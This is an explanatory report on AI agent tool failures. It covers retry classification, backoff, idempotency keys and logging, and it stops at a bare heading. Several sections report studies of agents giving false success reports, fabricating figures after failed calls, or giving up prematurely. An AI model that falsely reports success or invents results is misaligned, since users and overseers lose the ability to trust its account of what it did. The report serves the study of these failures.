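# Retryable and permanent failures in AI agent runs, and whether agents report failure honestly

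## What counts as a failure in an agent run

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, which may read files, query a database, run commands on a computer or send requests to another company's service. Each use of a tool is a tool call. An agent run is one attempt at a task through a series of these calls, and it ends in a final report to the user or in a forced stop. Calls fail for ordinary software reasons, such as an overloaded server, an expired password or a moved file. A transient, or retryable, failure may pass if the agent repeats the same call later. A permanent failure will recur however often the agent repeats the call unchanged.

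The user usually doesn't watch the run and reads only the agent's report at the end. When that report is wrong, the agent may not have noticed that something failed, or it may have noticed and not reported it. These two lapses are easy to confuse because they produce the same false report.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch last quarter's sales figures from the company's data service and write a one-page summary. The service holds 200 rows, one for each shop. The agent has tools for querying the service and for reading and writing files in a shared folder.

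*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then follows, and other agents follow much the same one. The software around the model assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as "query the data service for the third quarter". If the response is a tool request, the software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model for another response. A smooth run of the example needs two tool calls, one to fetch the rows and one to save the summary, and then a message telling the user where the summary is.

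That surrounding software is the harness. It runs the tool calls, returns the results, enforces permissions, sometimes retries failed calls, and ends the run at a step or spending limit. The model does less than the word "agent" suggests. It emits requests for the harness to act on and, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, "never runs anything".

So the model's only information about the data service is the text that the harness gives it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, call the first request to the model that contains a failed result the "decision step". The model can then repeat the call, change it, call something else or answer in words. Some failures never reach that step. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has tool errors, which the model reads, and protocol errors, which,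 according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model never sees.

The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which Codex treats as the signal that the work is over, without checking at that step that the file exists. In the toolkit that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* documents, a run in which the model finishes normally gets the result type "success". This could easily mislead a newcomer, because a run that ends with "the service refused me access, so there is no summary" gets the same label. The label describes how the loop ended, so a developer who wants the work itself checked has to add a check. Other labels mark forced stops, such as reaching the limit on turns or spending. Those results contain no final text, so the user gets a status but no report.

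### Four responses from the data service

The right next step depends on what the first call returns. If it returns a 503, the standard web code for a temporarily unavailable service, the request itself is fine and the same call may work in a minute.

If the model leaves the required "quarter" argument empty and the error names the missing value, repeating the same call will fail again. The model can easily correct the call, but only if it sees the error. The Model Context Protocol proposal *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, since accepted into the standard, moved errors about invalid arguments into the class that the model sees so that it could make that correction.

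A 403 error means that the service could interpret the request but refused it, perhaps because the agent lacks a required access token. Repeating or rewording the request will not give the agent the missing permission.

All three are signalled failures, meaning that the response includes an error. In the fourth case, the response has the success code 200 but contains 100 rows instead of 200. This is a silent failure, because the call appears to have worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) and similar work on distributed systems treat this as a known hazard. The paper lists it as "partial success", where an internal fault lets only part of an operation through and the service may return no error. Silent failures are not limited to missing rows. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how agents recover,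 also injects stale values and factual errors. In each of these cases, the call itself runs normally and only the returned data is wrong, so there is no malfunction in the call for the agent to detect.

Some silent failures are much easier to detect than others. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a stock count that comes back negative. A careful reader can catch this from the response alone, because the value is impossible even though its format is valid. A list truncated to 100 well-formed rows has no such visible error. The model can detect the missing rows if the response also gives the total as 200, or if the user mentioned 200 shops. Otherwise it has no way to tell, and "failed to notice" is a rather harsh description.

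Many errors are neither clearly retryable nor clearly permanent. A reply of only "query failed" is an ambiguous failure, because the agent cannot tell from it whether repeating the call could work. Woo and colleagues put missing files and non-zero exit codes (a program's signal that it did not finish properly) in this group, since the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report the problem to the user.

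### The call, the route and the task

"It failed" can refer to a single call, a route, or the whole task. A route fails when a tool or source will not provide the needed data whatever the agent sends it. The task fails when no action open to the agent will complete it. From here on, "terminal failure" means only a failure of the task, although some products use "terminal error" for a permanent failure of one call.

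| Response | The call | The route (the data service) | The task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503 | Failed, may work later | Open | Open |
| Empty required argument | Fails every time as written | Open to a corrected call | Open |
| 403 | Fails every time with this access | Closed | Open if the agent may use another source |
| 200 with half the rows | Appears to have worked | Uncertain; a second query might return the rest | Open, but the summary will be wrong if the gap goes unnoticed |

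The third row is the difficult case. Suppose the shared folder holds an export of the same sales figures, and the agent is allowed to read it. Then the 403 means that the call and the route have failed permanently, but the agent can still complete the task. Without the export, the same 403 ends the task, so nobody can tell from the error alone whether the task can still be completed.

Chen and colleagues assign each test episode to one of three conditions. In the first, the original path still works and retrying can succeed. In the second, that path is blocked and the agent must switch to an equivalent tool. In the third, every path is blocked and the agent should stop and escalate. They fix the condition in advance because random faults make agents hard to judge. An agent that retries everything looks robust whenever the fault happens to clear, and a sensible move can still score badly if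 the fault persists.

Published advice on permission denials differs because some of it covers when to end the run and some covers when to give up on a single source. Woo and colleagues class a permission denial as unrecoverable and say the agent should stop and tell the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) give a second model guidance for supervising an agent. It says that after such a denial the agent should skip the retry and either use an alternative source or honestly report that the data is unavailable. Woo and colleagues' rule suits a run with one source, but would make the agent quit too early if it had a second.

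An agent's options depend partly on what it is permitted to do. Kaynar and colleagues run agents on a real file system where some files deny reading. An agent could fix this by changing the file's permission settings, which the researchers block in their main set-up and allow in a separate one, so the same denial leaves the agent with different options in each. If an agent finds a colleague's access token in a configuration file, using it would probably produce the figures. But the agent is not permitted to use the token, so finding it does not make the task possible in the relevant sense.

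The right response to a permanent fault also depends on which tools are available. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, some tasks form a single chain of calls and others contain interchangeable tools. When a tool fails permanently, the agent should switch to a substitute if there is one, but in a single chain it can only end the run gracefully.

Whether a failure is permanent also depends on how long the agent can wait. A 503 during overnight maintenance is transient, but it is still permanent for an agent that will reach its step limit in ten minutes. The user can sometimes reopen a closed task because, as Bolin points out, the last message of a turn may be a question. If the agent ends its turn with "I need a token with access to the sales data", the user can supply one and the task can continue.

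"The task cannot be done" is a much bigger claim than "the call failed". The agent has direct evidence that a call failed, but to say the task cannot be done, it needs to know something about every other permitted route, including ones it has not tried.

### What the final report can claim

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records everything the agent did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Comparing the agent's final report with the outcome gives four main possibilities.

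In a true success, the agent says the summary is done, and a summary of all 200 rows is in the folder. In a false success, the agent claims to have completed the task, or some step of it, when it has not. An honest failure report tells the user what the agent did not do and gives the true reason: "The data service refused access, so I have not written the summary." If the agent admits the failure but blames a formatting problem for what was really a 403 error, the report is not honest, and the user will try to fix the wrong thing.

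The fourth possibility is a false report that the task is impossible. The agent receives the 403, never looks in the shared folder, and tells the user that the figures cannot be obtained. Kaynar and colleagues call the behaviour behind such reports "premature abandonment", which means giving up after one error without trying alternatives. An agent that gives up this way can still report it truthfully, for example by saying "The service refused access and I did not look for another source."

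False success often comes with invented content, but either can occur alone. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately. It defines "false success" as an unsupported claim that an unavailable action, check or task succeeded, and "fabricated detail" as concrete content, such as a number or a quotation, that depends on evidence the model never received. An agent that says "I have saved the summary" after a 403 error reports false success without fabricating any detail. "I could not reach the service, but revenue was probably around 40,000" admits the failure but fabricates a figure, which the paper's rules do not excuse because of the word "probably".

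Researchers also differ over what a report should be compared with. Kaynar and colleagues grade the final answer against the known correct answer. Zhu and colleagues, in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, check whether the evidence shown to the model justified the claim. The two tests usually agree, but an agent that invents a revenue total that happens to be correct passes the first and fails the second. Kaynar and colleagues also count runs that state no result or produce no answer at all as "honest failure", a label that doesn't fit silence well. The rates of false reporting given later depend on choices like these.

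### Not noticing and not telling

A false report is a lie, in the ordinary sense, only if the agent believes it is false, so an agent that never registered the missing rows did not lie about them.

Kaynar and colleagues give an example similar to the data service. A read returned half of the rows in a table, and the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was 48,750. The agent had correctly added up the rows it received, but "across all rows" was false. They call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and builds its answer on that data. To the user this is a false success like any other, but on this account the agent was not concealing a fault, because it had not detected one.

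An agent might instead receive the 403 and then announce that the summary is ready. Dishonesty is a more natural suspicion here, because the refusal was in the text the model read, but the transcript may not rule out other explanations. The model may have misread the error. In a long run, the refusal may also no longer have been in the model's context, because harnesses shorten long conversations by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may not survive this, and an error message could presumably be lost in the same way.

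The clearest evidence that an agent did not report a failure it had noticed would be a run in which the model writes in its working notes that the result looks incomplete, then describes the figures in its final report as covering all 200 shops. Such notes show that the model registered the gap, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it didn't, since a model need not write down everything that affects its output. What a test can establish therefore depends heavily on its design. Zhu and colleagues show the model a visible failure before it writes anything, which rules out the possibility that the failure never reached it, although the model could still misread it. A test with silently missing rows mostly measures whether the agent notices that they are missing.

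An agent can also miss a failure that another agent didn't report. Some harnesses let an agent delegate part of its task to a subagent, a second model run with its own new conversation. In Anthropic's toolkit, only the subagent's final response goes back to the first agent. If the subagent gets the 403 but replies that it has fetched the figures, the first agent receives that reply as an ordinary tool result, with no error attached, and may pass the claim on to the user.

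## How the software around an agent sorts errors and decides when to stop

The harness receives the response to every tool call before the model does, so ordinary code handles each failure first. The code has to detect that the call failed and classify the failure. It can then retry the call, pass the error to the model, or end the run. If a retry works, the error may never reach the model.

### Detecting a failed call

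Harnesses detect most failures from fields that a program can check without interpreting prose. A web service returns an HTTP status, a three-digit code in which the 400s mean a problem with the request and the 500s a problem at the server. A tool that runs inside the harness's own program usually raises an exception, which interrupts the code and passes an error object to its caller. Other code can check the exception's type, such as a timeout or a denied permission. A command-line program returns an exit code, and zero conventionally means success.

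The software then returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents an `is_error` field that developers can set to true when they return a failed result to Claude, Anthropic's model. Its examples use the field both for a weather service that returned an HTTP 500 error and for a call that lacked its required location. Only the accompanying text distinguishes the two, so the model can't tell from the flag alone whether to repeat the call.

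Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, divides failures into protocol errors and tool errors. A request that is malformed or names an unknown tool produces a protocol error with a numeric code. If the tool itself fails, for instance because a date is out of range, the exchange still counts as successful, but its result has `isError` set to true. A harness that checks only whether the exchange succeeded will miss the failure. The standard says harnesses should pass tool errors to the model and may pass on protocol errors. The protocol's TypeScript toolkit, whose protocol errors never reach the model, is stricter than the standard requires.

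In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) measured how much a program can learn from these fields alone. Mehan sent deliberately bad requests to ten servers from the protocol's public registry, mostly asking for tools that didn't exist or giving arguments of the wrong type, and collected 21 failures. The machine-readable fields identified 18 of them as failures. In the other three, the fields indicated success even though the text described an error.

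In eight cases the fields contained the code −32602, which also narrowed the remedy to "fix the request". But five of those were unknown tools and three were invalid arguments, which need different fixes. No result had a machine-readable cause, though someone reading the text could identify the cause in 19 cases. Neither the fields nor the text ever gave a retry delay or an assurance that repeating the call was safe.

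Mehan avoided causing rate limits, outages and timeouts, the failures for which a server would be most likely to specify a retry delay. The sample is also small, and Mehan coded it alone, so the proportions are weak evidence about servers in general. The finding that the fields were missing is more reliable, because the standard doesn't define any such fields for an ordinary failed result.

Some failures look like successes because of how developers write their tools. CallSphere, a software vendor, advises developers to return an expected error as a normal text result instead of raising an exception. The model can read that text, but a harness that watches for exceptions won't detect the error. Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK*, which documents an error handler for Google's Agent Development Kit, warns that by default the handler doesn't retry a tool that reports its problem inside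 a successful result. The developer has to add a check for such errors, for example by looking for a "status" field set to "error".

### Sorting the failure

After the harness detects a failed call, it has to classify the error. *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, puts classification first because the recovery strategy depends on it. The guidance treats throttling and temporary unavailability as retryable, and authentication errors, invalid inputs and permission denials as not retryable.

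Temporal, which makes software that keeps long-running programs going through crashes, divides retryable failures into two kinds because they need different waits. In its *Error handling*, a transient failure is a one-off, such as a request sent while someone is replacing a network cable, and a prompt retry fixes it. An intermittent failure, such as hitting a rate limit, keeps recurring until something resets, so the retries need to be further apart. This report has so far called both kinds transient. Temporal's example of a permanent failure is a request with a malformed email address.

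Temporal also lets either side of the call decide which errors are permanent. The author of a tool can set a non-retryable flag on an error, which applies to every program that uses the tool. Or the calling program can list the error types that it won't retry, which is useful when the same error is permanent for one caller but not for another. A missing sales file may be fatal to an agent that needs it now, but an agent waiting for tonight's export should check again later.

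Temporal advises developers to use the flag only where a retry is certain to fail, and otherwise to let limits on time and attempts end the retries. This is sensible for most software, because retrying a permanent fault wastes a few attempts, while giving up on a transient one abandons a route that was about to work. The argument is somewhat weaker for agents, because the model might be able to correct the call or use another source straight away, and every pointless retry delays that.

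An error's category can also be lost as the error passes through the software. Temporal checks only the outermost error, so if a developer catches a non-retryable error and wraps it in a generic one to add context, the flag is lost and Temporal starts retrying again. Similarly, when a tool throws an exception, the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript toolkit puts the exception's message into the result as text, so a harness has to interpret that text instead of checking the exception's type. AWS's advice to classify failures where they occur avoids both problems, provided that later layers keep the label.

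Even at the point of failure, some common signals are hard to sort.

The status 429 means "too many requests", and the usual response is to wait. But OpenAI also returns 429 when a project has reached its spending limit or an organisation its usage limit, and then waiting a minute doesn't help because somebody has to raise the limit. A harness can tell these cases apart by reading the more specific error code in the response. It should send fewer requests if the code is `slow_down`, but a person has to step in if it is `project_spend_limit_exceeded`. The status given for the same error can also vary. One version of OpenAI's error list puts "Slow Down" under 503, while the company's guide to rate limits puts it under 429.

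A 429 or 503 response may include a Retry-After header, which gives the time to wait, and OpenAI tells developers to follow it. This is the best timing signal available because it comes from the service that is refusing the calls. The delay is easy to lose when an MCP server passes on the error, because the standard has no field for it. A server that receives a 429 with a 30-second Retry-After has to put the delay in the error text or drop it.

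A 500 status means something went wrong inside the server. For its own API, OpenAI recommends retrying after a brief wait. That usually makes sense, but a 500 can also come from a bug that the same request triggers every time, which makes the error permanent for that request. The status code doesn't distinguish the two cases, so about the best a harness can do is retry a few times and then try a different approach.

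A 404 means "not found". Temporal lists a missing record among its examples of permanent failures, and an identical call will normally fail again. A retry can succeed, though, if another program has only just created the record and it isn't visible yet. Some services also return 404 for records that exist but that the caller isn't allowed to see. For an agent, the more important possibility is that the identifier may be wrong. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's documentation, a tool can't find a note called "drafts" and returns an error stating that the only known note is "welcome". Repeating that call would fail again, but the model can use the error to correct the name immediately.

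Exit codes are even less uniform, because each program defines its own. The search program grep returns 1 when it runs properly and finds no matching line. A test suite typically returns a non-zero code when it finds a failing test, which is what the agent ran it to find out. Neither command is broken in these cases, and retrying it is pointless, so the harness should normally pass the code and the program's output to the model.

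The call to the model can also fail. If the model's service returns a 503 in the middle of a run, the harness has to decide without the model whether to wait or stop. LangChain, a library for building agents, has a retry handler for model calls with the same defaults as its handler for tools.

### Waiting, and counting the attempts

Before a retry, the harness has to decide how long to wait. Fixed short intervals are risky during an outage, because hundreds of programs that failed together will all return together and may overload the service again. Engineers call this a thundering herd. Exponential backoff doubles the maximum wait after each failure, and jitter adds randomness so that the programs spread out. AWS recommends the version with "full jitter":

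delay = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^n))

Here n is the number of retries already made. With a base of one second and a cap of 60 seconds, the harness picks its first delay at random between 0 and 1 second, the next between 0 and 2, then between 0 and 4, and so on until the upper limit stops growing at 60.

LangChain's tool handler also doubles its delays up to 60 seconds, but it varies each one by only up to 25 per cent either way. When the nominal delay is 4 seconds, its retries fall between 3 and 5 seconds. Full jitter would spread them over twice the time, from 0 to 4 seconds, although some programs would retry almost at once. LangChain makes only two retries by default, after nominal delays of about one and two seconds if the count starts from zero. That is long enough for a dropped connection but not for a rate limit that resets every minute, so many intermittent failures will use up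 the retries and appear as errors. The defaults in Google Cloud's *Retry strategy*, for calls to Google's models, allow up to five attempts with the same doubling and cap. AWS suggests setting the number of retries by the type of failure, with more aggressive retries for transient errors and fewer, slower ones for rate limits.

Retries in different layers multiply. Suppose the library that contacts a data service tries each request three times, the harness runs a failing tool three times, and the model makes the same call three times. If the service stays down, it receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. The transcript shows only three failed calls, because the library and harness retry without reporting each attempt to the model. A developer reading it could easily conclude that the agent had retried very little.

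Restate, which makes similar software to Temporal's, warns about this in its guide to running agents built with Vercel's AI toolkit. Restate and the toolkit both retry failed model calls, and each Restate retry repeats the toolkit's whole set of attempts. According to the guide, a limit of three in Restate and two in the toolkit gives up to six attempts. That is right if the toolkit's limit counts every attempt, but the total would be nine if it counts only retries after the first attempt, as the equivalent settings in LangChain and Google's kit do. Google's documentation states that three retries mean four attempts. Developers combining several layers would benefit from checking whether each limit counts all attempts or only retries.

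The simplest remedy is to leave retries to one layer. Temporal's sample code for Google's kit turns off the model library's own retries so that only Temporal's policy applies. If several layers must retry, a retry budget can cap the total. AWS recommends one budget for each run and another across all runs, because a thousand agents that each stay within a limit of three retries can still send 3,000 extra requests to an already overloaded server. AWS's shared budget uses a circuit breaker, a counter in a fast database that every run updates. When the total reaches the limit, the system blocks further retries from all runs.

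All this assumes that repeating the call is harmless. A retry can duplicate an action such as a payment if the original call worked and only the reply got lost.

### When to give up on an ambiguous error

A reply of "query failed" fits no category, but repeated failures are evidence that the fault is permanent. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers. The frameworks described here use fixed limits instead.

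Suppose the data service has a fault and, before the first call, the chance that this fault is permanent is p. If it is transient, each attempt has a chance q of finding that it has cleared. A permanent fault makes all of the first k attempts fail, whereas a transient fault does so with probability (1 − q)^k. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the fault is permanent after k failures:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^k)

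The next attempt can work only if the fault is transient and has cleared, so its chance of success is q times the remaining chance that the fault is transient. The table uses p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, counts a success as 10, and subtracts 1 for each attempt.

| Failures so far | Chance the fault is permanent | Chance the next attempt works | Expected value of the next attempt, less its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
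| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.18 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.11 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.06 | −0.4 |

A fourth attempt is only just worth making. A fifth or later one isn't, because each failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will succeed. The harness therefore stops after four failures, when there is still a 13 per cent chance that the fault is transient. It would be honest to report that four attempts failed, but not that the data is permanently unavailable.

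The limit depends on the value of success and the probability that the fault is permanent. If success is worth 100 instead of 10, the harness should stop after seven failures. If p, the initial probability of a permanent fault, is higher, at 0.6, it should stop after two. A fixed limit of three retries, or four attempts, matches the example but would be wrong in either of these cases.

In the formula, p is the chance, before the first call, that a permanent fault is present. If a developer estimates p from logs of calls that had already failed, the estimate already includes the first failure, so the count should start after that failure. With the same numbers, this allows one more attempt.

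The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, which is only plausible if they are far enough apart. Four calls within a second mostly hit the same outage at the same point. If q is only 0.05 for such rapid calls, four failures raise the probability that the error is permanent from 0.30 to just 0.34. The harness has then used up a typical retry limit with almost no new evidence, which is another reason to use backoff.

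### Passing the error to the model

When retries run out, or the error doesn't warrant a retry, the harness can pass the error to the model or stop. LangChain's default setting, "continue", returns the error details as the tool's result so that the model can try another approach. The alternative, "error", re-raises the exception and stops the agent.

Restate retries transient errors but not "terminal errors", its term for a permanent failure of one call. A terminal error doesn't have to end the run. By default, Vercel's toolkit turns a terminal error in a tool into a message to the model, and a developer who wants the agent to stop has to add that condition. In the sales example, the model could still look for the export in the shared folder after a terminal error from the data service.

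In Restate, if a step in a tool has its own retry limit and keeps failing for transient reasons, the tool ends with a terminal error once the retries run out. A terminal error can therefore mean that the request can never work or that a service was down for longer than the harness kept retrying. Unless the error message includes the cause, the model can't tell the user whether to fix something or try again later.

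After a failure, Google's handler gives the model guidance on reflecting and correcting the request, and the model tries again, up to three more times per tool by default. LangChain's handler first repeats the original call unchanged, which saves model calls but can't repair a bad argument. It also retries every exception that it has no classification for, so an error caused by a bad argument may lead to two useless retries before the error reaches the model.

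| Handler | What a retry does | When the retries run out, by default |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain, tool retries | Repeats the same call | The model receives the error as a message |
| Restate with Vercel's toolkit, steps with their own limit | Repeats the step inside the tool | The tool fails with a terminal error, which goes to the model as a message |
| Google's kit, Python | The model revises the call | The handler raises the original error |
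| Google's kit, Go | The model revises the call | The model receives a message telling it to stop using the tool |

The last two rows are the Python and Go versions of the same plugin, so a team that moves its agent from Python to Go without changing this setting will get a different outcome from the same failure. LangChain's "continue" setting applies only to exceptions on its retry list, and all others pass straight through. If a developer narrows that list to timeouts to avoid wasting retries on permission errors, a permission error will no longer be turned into a message and, unless other code catches it, will end a run that could have continued with another source.

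When the model receives the error, the wording strongly affects whether the agent recovers. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) surveyed 150 widely used MCP servers and tested agents on tool-use tasks with injected failures. For rate limits, the servers' advice was typically to wait, without naming the call to repeat. Agents given such advice recovered in 6% of trials, compared with 88% when the message named the call. Most advice on credential errors was to run a terminal command, change a configuration or open a web page, which an agent limited to the server's tools can't do. Agents recovered from expired credentials in 45% of trials when the message gave a terminal command, and in 84% when it named the login tool instead.

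A harness can sort a failure correctly and pass it on, and the agent can still fail the task because the error message was written for a human developer. Changing the agent's prompt can also help. A one-sentence prompt that removed the unusable step brought recovery from expired credentials to 82%, almost as high as rewriting the server's message did. The difference of 82 percentage points from naming one call is hard to dismiss, but these figures come from artificial failures in a benchmark, so the gains elsewhere may well be smaller.

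A developer can also decide in advance what the agent should do when a tool fails. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends falling back to a substitute, a reduced service or a manual process. This makes recovery less dependent on the model's judgement. The final report then needs to mention the substitution, because the result may differ from what the user asked for, such as a summary based on last week's export instead of current data.

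### Loops and limits

A harness that passes errors to the model risks letting it keep making calls that fail. It can check for this by comparing each call with recent ones. A simple detector stops the run, or adds a warning to the prompt, when the same tool has received the same arguments and returned the same result several times in a row.

That check catches the simplest loops but misses a model that changes one word of its query each time or alternates between two broken tools. It can also wrongly flag an agent that checks on a long job every minute and keeps receiving "still running", so polling tools need an exemption or a higher limit. Google's handler counts failures per tool, which catches the reworded query, but it will also cut off a model that is fixing its arguments one at a time. The count normally covers one run, but a developer can extend it to all runs and all users, and then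 one user's failures count towards everyone's limit.

Because no detector catches everything, harnesses also set limits that apply regardless of what the agent is doing. The February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a `max_turns` setting for its Agents SDK, where each turn is one call to the model. Google's kit has a similar setting for the number of model calls. Such a limit ends a loop without explaining it, and "turn limit exceeded" could equally mean a loop, a slow but productive run or an impossible task. In a single anecdotal example, *Errors received with Agents SDK*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that runs sometimes use all 50 permitted turns and that the trace viewer gives no details about the errors.

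A limit on turns doesn't directly limit requests or spending. If each turn makes one tool call and each call involves nine hidden attempts, 50 turns can produce 450 requests. The cost of the model grows faster than the number of turns, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens (the units of text providers charge for), the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten turns and 1,275,000 over 50. Five times as many turns means about 23 times the input cost, before any discount for repeated text. A developer who mainly cares about the bill is better off limiting spending directly.

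### What the log records when a run ends

Frameworks record a forced stop in different ways. OpenAI's toolkit raises an exception called `MaxTurnsExceeded`. Restate's default policy for a whole agent run is to pause it when the retries run out, so that someone can fix the cause and resume it. Genkit, an open-source framework for AI applications, gives failed background runs the status "failed", "aborted" or "expired" (*Agent error handling*). When the server manages an agent's state, Genkit also saves the history up to the last good turn, so the developer can rerun the failed turn without starting again.

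A developer then has to turn these endings into a record of which runs succeeded. A natural way to write it in Python is:

```python
try:
    result = run_agent(task)
    record("success")
except Exception:
    record("failure")
```

This code records a success whenever `run_agent` returns without raising an exception, and an agent has several ways to fail without raising one.

This record, like the "success" label in Anthropic's toolkit, depends only on how the loop ended. Under LangChain's default, the harness returns a 403 to the model as a message, so no exception reaches the logging code. This is true whether the agent then admits it wrote no summary or claims it did.

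Reaching the turn limit can leave the same record. OpenAI's toolkit lets developers add a handler that replaces the `MaxTurnsExceeded` exception with a final output of their own. The documentation's example is "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request." This is much better for the user than a crash, but the run now returns an ordinary result, which the code above records as a success. Adding the handler would therefore raise an application's logged success rate without completing any more tasks.

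According to Genkit, a failed turn in its Python agents returns a response with the finish reason "failed" instead of raising an exception. Transport errors, such as a dropped connection, do raise exceptions. The logging code would therefore catch a dropped connection but miss a failed turn, and the developer might trust it because it had worked in a test with the network unplugged.

The harness may also detect and log an error correctly without the user ever seeing it. For example, IBM's agent platform lets a developer attach an error message to a step in a workflow. The platform logs the message for debugging but doesn't show it to the user unless the developer arranges that.

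Checking the finish reason fixes the Genkit case but not the 403, where the loop finished normally. Catching the 403 requires separate log entries for how the loop ended, which tool errors remained unresolved, and whether a check found the summary in the folder. If a run has an unresolved error, somebody should compare the final message with the files. The error alone doesn't prove that the task failed, since the agent may have found the figures elsewhere.

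## Calls that may have worked: timeouts and repeated side effects

A query for sales figures only reads data, so an unnecessary retry does little harm. But a payment has a side effect, meaning it changes something outside the run, and a retry can make that change twice.

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to send $500 to a supplier, and no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The harness stops waiting and records a timeout. The agent sees the same timeout whether the request was lost and nobody paid the supplier, or the service made the payment and its reply was lost.

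| | The payment did not happen | The payment happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retries | The supplier receives $500 | The supplier receives $1,000 |
| The agent does not retry | The supplier receives nothing | The supplier receives $500 |

Whether the agent should retry depends on whether the payment went through. If it has to guess, the better choice depends on the chance that the payment went through and the cost of each mistake. If a duplicate payment costs D and a missed payment costs M, retrying is better only when that chance is below M / (D + M). For example, if recovering a duplicate costs 100 and missing the payment costs 20, the threshold is one in six. But the agent can't estimate the chance from the timeout.

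An explicit error, like a timeout, can leave it unclear whether a call worked. Stripe, a payments company, tells developers in its *Advanced error handling* guidance to treat the outcome of a request that returns a 500 error as unknown, because the operation may have had effects before the error.

*UndoBench* (2026) tested agents on actions that took effect but whose replies were lost. On five workflows with no protection against repeats, simply retrying duplicated the action in all 400 trials. On a database task, a rule against duplicate rows blocked every retry. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) simulated six services, including billing and email, and ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. It counted an episode as an exactly-once success if every required action happened and none happened too often. When the harness retried timeouts and server errors without telling the model, the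 exactly-once success rate fell from 72% to 50%.

### Making a repeat harmless

An idempotent call has the same effect whether the service carries it out once or several times. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending $500 is not. An idempotency key can make the payment idempotent. The agent or harness creates a unique string and sends it with the first request and every retry. If the service has already handled a request with that key, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. With a key, the total sent in the table's example would be $500 instead of $1,000.

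Retrying with a key works only if the first attempt carried the same key, since the service can't match a retry that has a key to an earlier request that had none. The service must also recognise a repeat while the first request is still running. The retry must have the same details as the first request, because a key identifies one particular payment.

Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key creates a new request. The window is 30 minutes in *Idempotent requests* from Chargebee, a billing company, so a run that pauses for longer than that may resume too late. If the outcome is still unknown after Stripe's window, Stripe tells developers to find out what happened rather than retry with the old key or a new one.

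An idempotency key makes a call safe to retry, but the retry may not show whether the original call worked. In version 1 of Stripe's API, if a payment request returns a 500 error, retrying it with the same key returns the same stored error. This prevents a second payment, but the agent still doesn't know whether the original payment went through.

In Li's simulations, agents duplicated actions in 28% of episodes when only some services accepted keys. When every action that needed a key could have one, the rate fell to 4%, and agents attached keys in 98% of episodes. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. A harness can prevent these duplicates by storing one key for each intended payment and substituting it for whatever key the model supplies on a retry.

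### Finding out what happened

In a status lookup, the agent asks the service about one operation by its identifier. An answer of "paid" means the call worked, but "not found" may not mean it failed. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the service saves the identifier in the same database transaction as the effect, so it can't save one without the other. Even then, a record may be missing because the transaction hasn't finished. A retry without a key is justified only if the lookup shows that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

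If the service has no status lookup, the agent can look for the call's effect, for instance by listing recent payments to the supplier. It has to identify the right payment, since there may be another for $500 from last week. The list must also be up to date, which many services don't guarantee straight after a change. Even then, the check is reliable only if the original request can't still complete afterwards.

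Li proves that this last condition is essential. Suppose a payment request has either been lost or will complete in two hours. For the first two hours, the agent sees a timeout and an empty list of payments in both cases. If it would retry a lost request within an hour, it will also retry the slow one, and the supplier gets paid twice. An agent can avoid this by checking the list only after the longest time a request can take, plus any delay before new payments appear there, but few services publish such a limit.

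The six strongest models in the experiment duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes when the reply was lost, because they usually checked whether the action had gone through before retrying. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. The check found no completed action, so the agent retried, and then the original request completed too.

Waiting helped when the delay was short and fixed. When requests completed after 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking had exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour succeeded in 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every action and a harness that attached them, the success rate was 94% and the average episode took a minute and a half.

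The strongest models duplicated actions less often when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through, in 13% of episodes compared with about 30% for unprotected actions they could check. They usually asked a human operator when there was no list to consult, but trusted an empty result when there was one. This suggests that a check that can miss recent actions gives agents false confidence. It is not a reason to remove status pages, because only one kind of action in the test lacked a list and the simulated operator could see what had really happened.

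### RetryBench

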